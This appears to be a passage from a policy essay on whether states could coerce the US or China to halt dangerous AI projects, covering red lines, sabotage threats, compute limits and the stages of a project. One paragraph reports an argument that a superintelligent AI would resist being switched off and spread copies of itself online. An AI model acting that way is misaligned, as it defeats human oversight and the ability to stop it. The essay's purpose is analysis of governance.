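The most important difference in the AI case is the target. Demands to halt a nuclear programme worked best when a superpower made them to a country that depended on it. The most likely targets of an AI demand are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and don't rely on each other for protection. Governments have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of great powers, but have always decided against it. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy looked at options for stopping China's programme that included using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking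 Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, after China had the bomb. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed.

Coe argues that the United States could keep its allies from getting nuclear weapons only because the Soviet Union was restraining its own allies, since each superpower would otherwise have armed its allies in response to the other. If Coe is right, the nuclear record mostly shows what two rivals can do to third countries when they agree, and would be a better guide to a joint American and Chinese demand that a smaller state halt an AI project than to a demand by either on the other.

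## Preventing the start compared with stopping work in progress

American sanctions have kept countries from starting nuclear programmes far more often than they have ended programmes already underway. Judging whether the same would hold for AI requires deciding when an AI project starts, and there may be no clear starting point.

### What counts as the start

A government could consider a dangerous AI project to have started when the chips are ordered, when the first training run begins, or when AI systems begin doing research without people. A red line at intelligence recursion is meant to prevent the last of these, but it may not happen on any particular day. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, most of them from leading AI companies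 and universities. Seventeen described a gradual progression in which AI speeds up programming, then takes over parts of the research, and eventually does all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages have arguably arrived, because AI agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering.

A demand not to begin a recursion is partly deterrent and partly compellent. Nobody has taken that step yet, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for it, so a company that obeyed would have to change course and might no longer need many of the chips it had bought. Under Sechser's rule, which depends only on material facts, the demand is deterrent, though the company's managers could feel that they were being ordered to abandon years of work.

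At almost any point, the demander can tell the rival either to give up what it has or merely not to take the next step. The rival can meet the milder demand by doing nothing, which is easier to explain at home. But the milder demand is easier to accept only if what the rival already has is useful by itself. For example, a data centre can still rent out its chips if it never trains a frontier model, but a finished model earns nothing if nobody is allowed to run it.

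### Who is upsetting the status quo?

In their RAND commentary, Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the pursuit of total dominance is what is unilateral and coercive, that states could even consider it an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage such a project is a way to preserve some balance of power.

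A threat can be both coercive and defensive, since "coercive" describes how it works and "defensive" describes why someone might be entitled to make it. The disagreement is about what counts as the status quo. If it is what people are physically doing, the demander wants to change it by stopping work the builder is already carrying on, but if it is the balance of power, the demander wants to preserve it against a change the builder is causing.

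The balance of power is a difficult baseline to use when two countries are close competitors. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, and that what matters is the gap between the two sides' capabilities. If the United States and China advance at about the same pace, neither project upsets the balance, even if both produce very powerful AI. Stopping only one country's project would upset the balance because the other country would pull ahead.

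The self-defence argument also depends on what the builder wants. A government that mainly wants better factories won't accept that it is seeking dominance, and if the country threatening it keeps building AI too, it can make the same accusation in return. The danger of losing control of the AI is a better justification for the threat because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry if it began a recursion. But a country that uses this argument to justify a threat can hardly begin a recursion itself.

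Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and no state has made a similar promise about superintelligence. This makes it harder to present a demand to halt as a defence of the existing order.

### One project in five stages

Suppose a rival orders 100,000 advanced chips for a new data centre, where it plans to train a model that can do AI research. The table follows this project from construction to wide use.

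| Stage | What the demander could ask | What outsiders could see | What a halt could still undo | What the rival would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and construction | Cancel the chips or leave the site without power | Building work, power lines, some chip purchases | Almost everything | Computing capacity for all purposes |
| Training run | End the run and admit inspectors | Heavy, steady power use | The rest of the run, but not saved copies | Weeks of work and perhaps its place in the race |
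| Finished weights | Leave the model unused | Very little | The model's use, but not its existence | The return on the training run |
| Automated research | Put people back in charge, or stop the research | Very little, unless insiders talk | Future discoveries, but not past ones | A possibly fast-growing advantage |
| Wide deployment | Withdraw the model | Most of its public use | Some uses, but not copies held elsewhere | Income, and services that people rely on |

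During construction, the site looks much like any other large data centre, so the rival could reasonably complain that the state making the demand was telling it to give up cloud computing. Many of the rival's citizens would agree.

Once a training run is underway, the demander has something more specific to stop. A sudden fall in power use would suggest that the rival had complied, but power use also falls when a run finishes, so a demander that acted late could mistake a completed run for an abandoned one.

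Once the weights exist, the rival can comply only by leaving a valuable model unused, and it could secretly run the model in another data centre. The party making the demand may not know which model to name in it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that a state might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

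Deployment makes the model visible again, but by then businesses and public services rely on it. To comply, the rival's government would have to take the model away from users who had done nothing to provoke the demand.

The training run is the last stage at which the side demanding a halt can both see the work and prevent the model from being finished. Nobody can test the finished model at that stage, so the evidence that it will be dangerous has to come from earlier models and forecasts.

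### Why stopping could be harder

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after someone demonstrates a new AI capability. Reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If the cost began at $900 million and fell by two-thirds each year, it would be $100 million after two years. By then, anyone who had stopped the original project might face a dozen imitators. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. The model is about keeping dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors, but a great power demanding that another halt its project would face the same problem.

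Dependence on AI also grows over time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "irreversible entanglement" between AI systems and the societies that rely on them. A government that withdrew a new model after a month would inconvenience its first customers, but withdrawing it after five years might interrupt payments, deliveries and access to hospital records.

The rival may also soon be able to resist. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a frontier project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and that better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. A demander's threat might therefore be believable during the training run but not a few months later.

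The AI might also resist. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off, and could spread copies of itself through the internet. The rival's government might then decide to comply and find that it couldn't. Punishing the government would achieve nothing, since coercion works only on those who are able to comply.

The commitment problem may also get worse as the project advances. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces such problems to large, rapid shifts in power. A half-built data centre shifts power slowly, so two governments would have time to adjust the terms of a deal. Recursive self-improvement might decide within months which government was stronger, so giving it up would require much more trust. By this reasoning, a deal is hardest to reach just before the project is due to succeed.

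### Why stopping could be easier

A running project is a particular activity at particular sites, whereas early AI research takes place in many companies and universities, and most of it looks like ordinary computer science. Suppose 50 laboratories are exploring methods that could lead to automated research, and two will succeed. A state that wants to prevent the start has to watch or threaten all 50, because it doesn't know which two will succeed. If it waits until those two begin large projects, it can direct its demand at them alone, provided it can identify them in time.

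A large project also needs electricity and working chips every day, and a country demanding a halt can threaten to interrupt both for as long as the work continues. Someone working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard needs very little that another country could cut off.

Evidence of danger may also be better once a project is underway. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. A threat might therefore be credible at that stage even if nobody would have believed it while the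 rival was still building its facilities.

Governments may get such evidence before a recursion. Mazarr expects a series of smaller "threat moments", such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or AI systems causing harm by themselves. If one involved the rival's model, the government demanding a halt could cite it as evidence.

The people building the AI might also become alarmed. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All those working at frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed it. A government that received a halt demand could ask its own experts whether the danger was real, and would probably trust them more than the rival making the demand. But the researchers were doing the work despite their worries. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed,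 and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A training run at a known site may be easier to stop than scattered early research is to prevent. After the run, stopping the project quickly becomes harder because the weights are easy to copy and the work is harder to see. The evidence of danger also improves, which makes the threat more believable but doesn't make the project easier to undo.

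### Early and late red lines

The same trade-off affects where states should draw their red lines. MIRI argues that a rival should have to cross the red line to do the unwanted thing, and that others should be able to monitor it. It thinks a red line at recursion is much too late. MAIM would allow a system that writes software by itself, but MIRI thinks the system's owner could quickly turn it into a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

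MIRI also doubts that states can permit useful AI while forbidding the dangerous kind, because AI tends to improve broadly. A company that builds a better programming model has probably also built a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task, so a foreign government is very unlikely to.

MIRI prefers to set the red line at chips and data centres. Its article on countries outside the proposed agreement argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter or detect forbidden work in those countries. This would probably work against most countries, but much less well against the United States or China, because MIRI is relying on them to lead the coalition.

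The two countries most likely to do dangerous AI work already have far more chips than the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. They have passed a limit that was meant to apply early, so enforcing it would mean compelling them to expose their chips or give them up. Proposals designed to prevent dangerous work from starting can therefore require compellence against these two countries.

A line based on compute would also have to be lowered repeatedly as algorithms improve. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that catch-up algorithmic progress might be 60-fold a year. If this means that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold each year, it would fall a hundredfold in less than 14 months, compared with more than four years at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues would let governments change the limits after the agreement took effect, but each reduction would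 be a new demand that a rival could refuse. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that threats would probably slow AI rather than halt it permanently, because developers will eventually be able to advance it without large data centres.

Developers could also divide the work among small sites, a problem that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines. A developer could split 10,000 H100s into 625 clusters of 16, the largest size that the draft agreement would leave unregistered, although slow connections between the clusters would make training take longer.

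Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation by themselves. A line drawn there does not restrict ordinary AI, so the rival has less to lose by respecting it. It also lets the demander wait for stronger evidence, but leaves less time to act and less chance of undoing what the rival has achieved.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines. One said that setting them too early could hold back beneficial work, but that late ones are "useless when you actually need them". Another thought that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a limit on operations is easy to state but is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

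### Advancing in small steps

A rival may never clearly cross the line. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. A line drawn at fully autonomous research is especially vulnerable to this. If work done by AI takes no time, the pace of research depends only on the share still done by people, so research speeds up as that share shrinks, before the line is crossed.

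| Share of research done by AI | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 55% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI did its share of the work instantly, research would be ten times faster while people still did a tenth of the work. The rival could truthfully say that its research wasn't fully autonomous. Equal increases in AI's share would also matter more as that share grew. Going from 50% to 55% would make research about 11% faster, while going from 90% to 95% would double its speed. Real gains would be smaller, because AI work takes time and experiments have to wait for chips. But a rival could still get much of the benefit of a recursion while keeping a few people in the process.

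Hendrycks and Khoja would deal with uncertain boundaries partly by keeping red lines ambiguous, because a rival can't safely stop just short of a line if it doesn't know exactly where the line is. They note that the law often relies on loosely defined terms such as "reasonable", whereas tax law avoids such terms and is particularly fragile. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not guide anyone's behaviour. If talks failed to make a line clear enough, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far.

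The comparison with law is only partly convincing. A court can decide what was reasonable and later courts can follow its decision, but rival governments have no judge, so each can interpret a vague line in its own favour. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the important decision-makers on both sides must already believe that going too far could provoke an attack. If one of them hasn't understood the danger, ambiguity makes a mistake more likely.

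Ambiguity may also have less effect on a rival that decides one step at a time. Suppose each of ten small steps has an independent 10% chance of provoking sabotage. A rival that plans to take all ten faces about a 65% chance of being sabotaged at some point. But if it considers each step separately, it sees only a 10% risk each time. After several steps without a response, it may decide that the demander is bluffing.

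*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes measures that governments could prepare in advance to make a coordinated halt possible. States could use an early line to require a rival to register its chips and large data centres, and a later one to require it to stop. Registering chips is a much smaller concession than giving them up, so it should take less pressure to obtain, and almost all of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured some form of transparency. But the rival would have to reveal where its chips were before anyone could show that its project was dangerous, and a government that feared sabotage might see little reason to agree.
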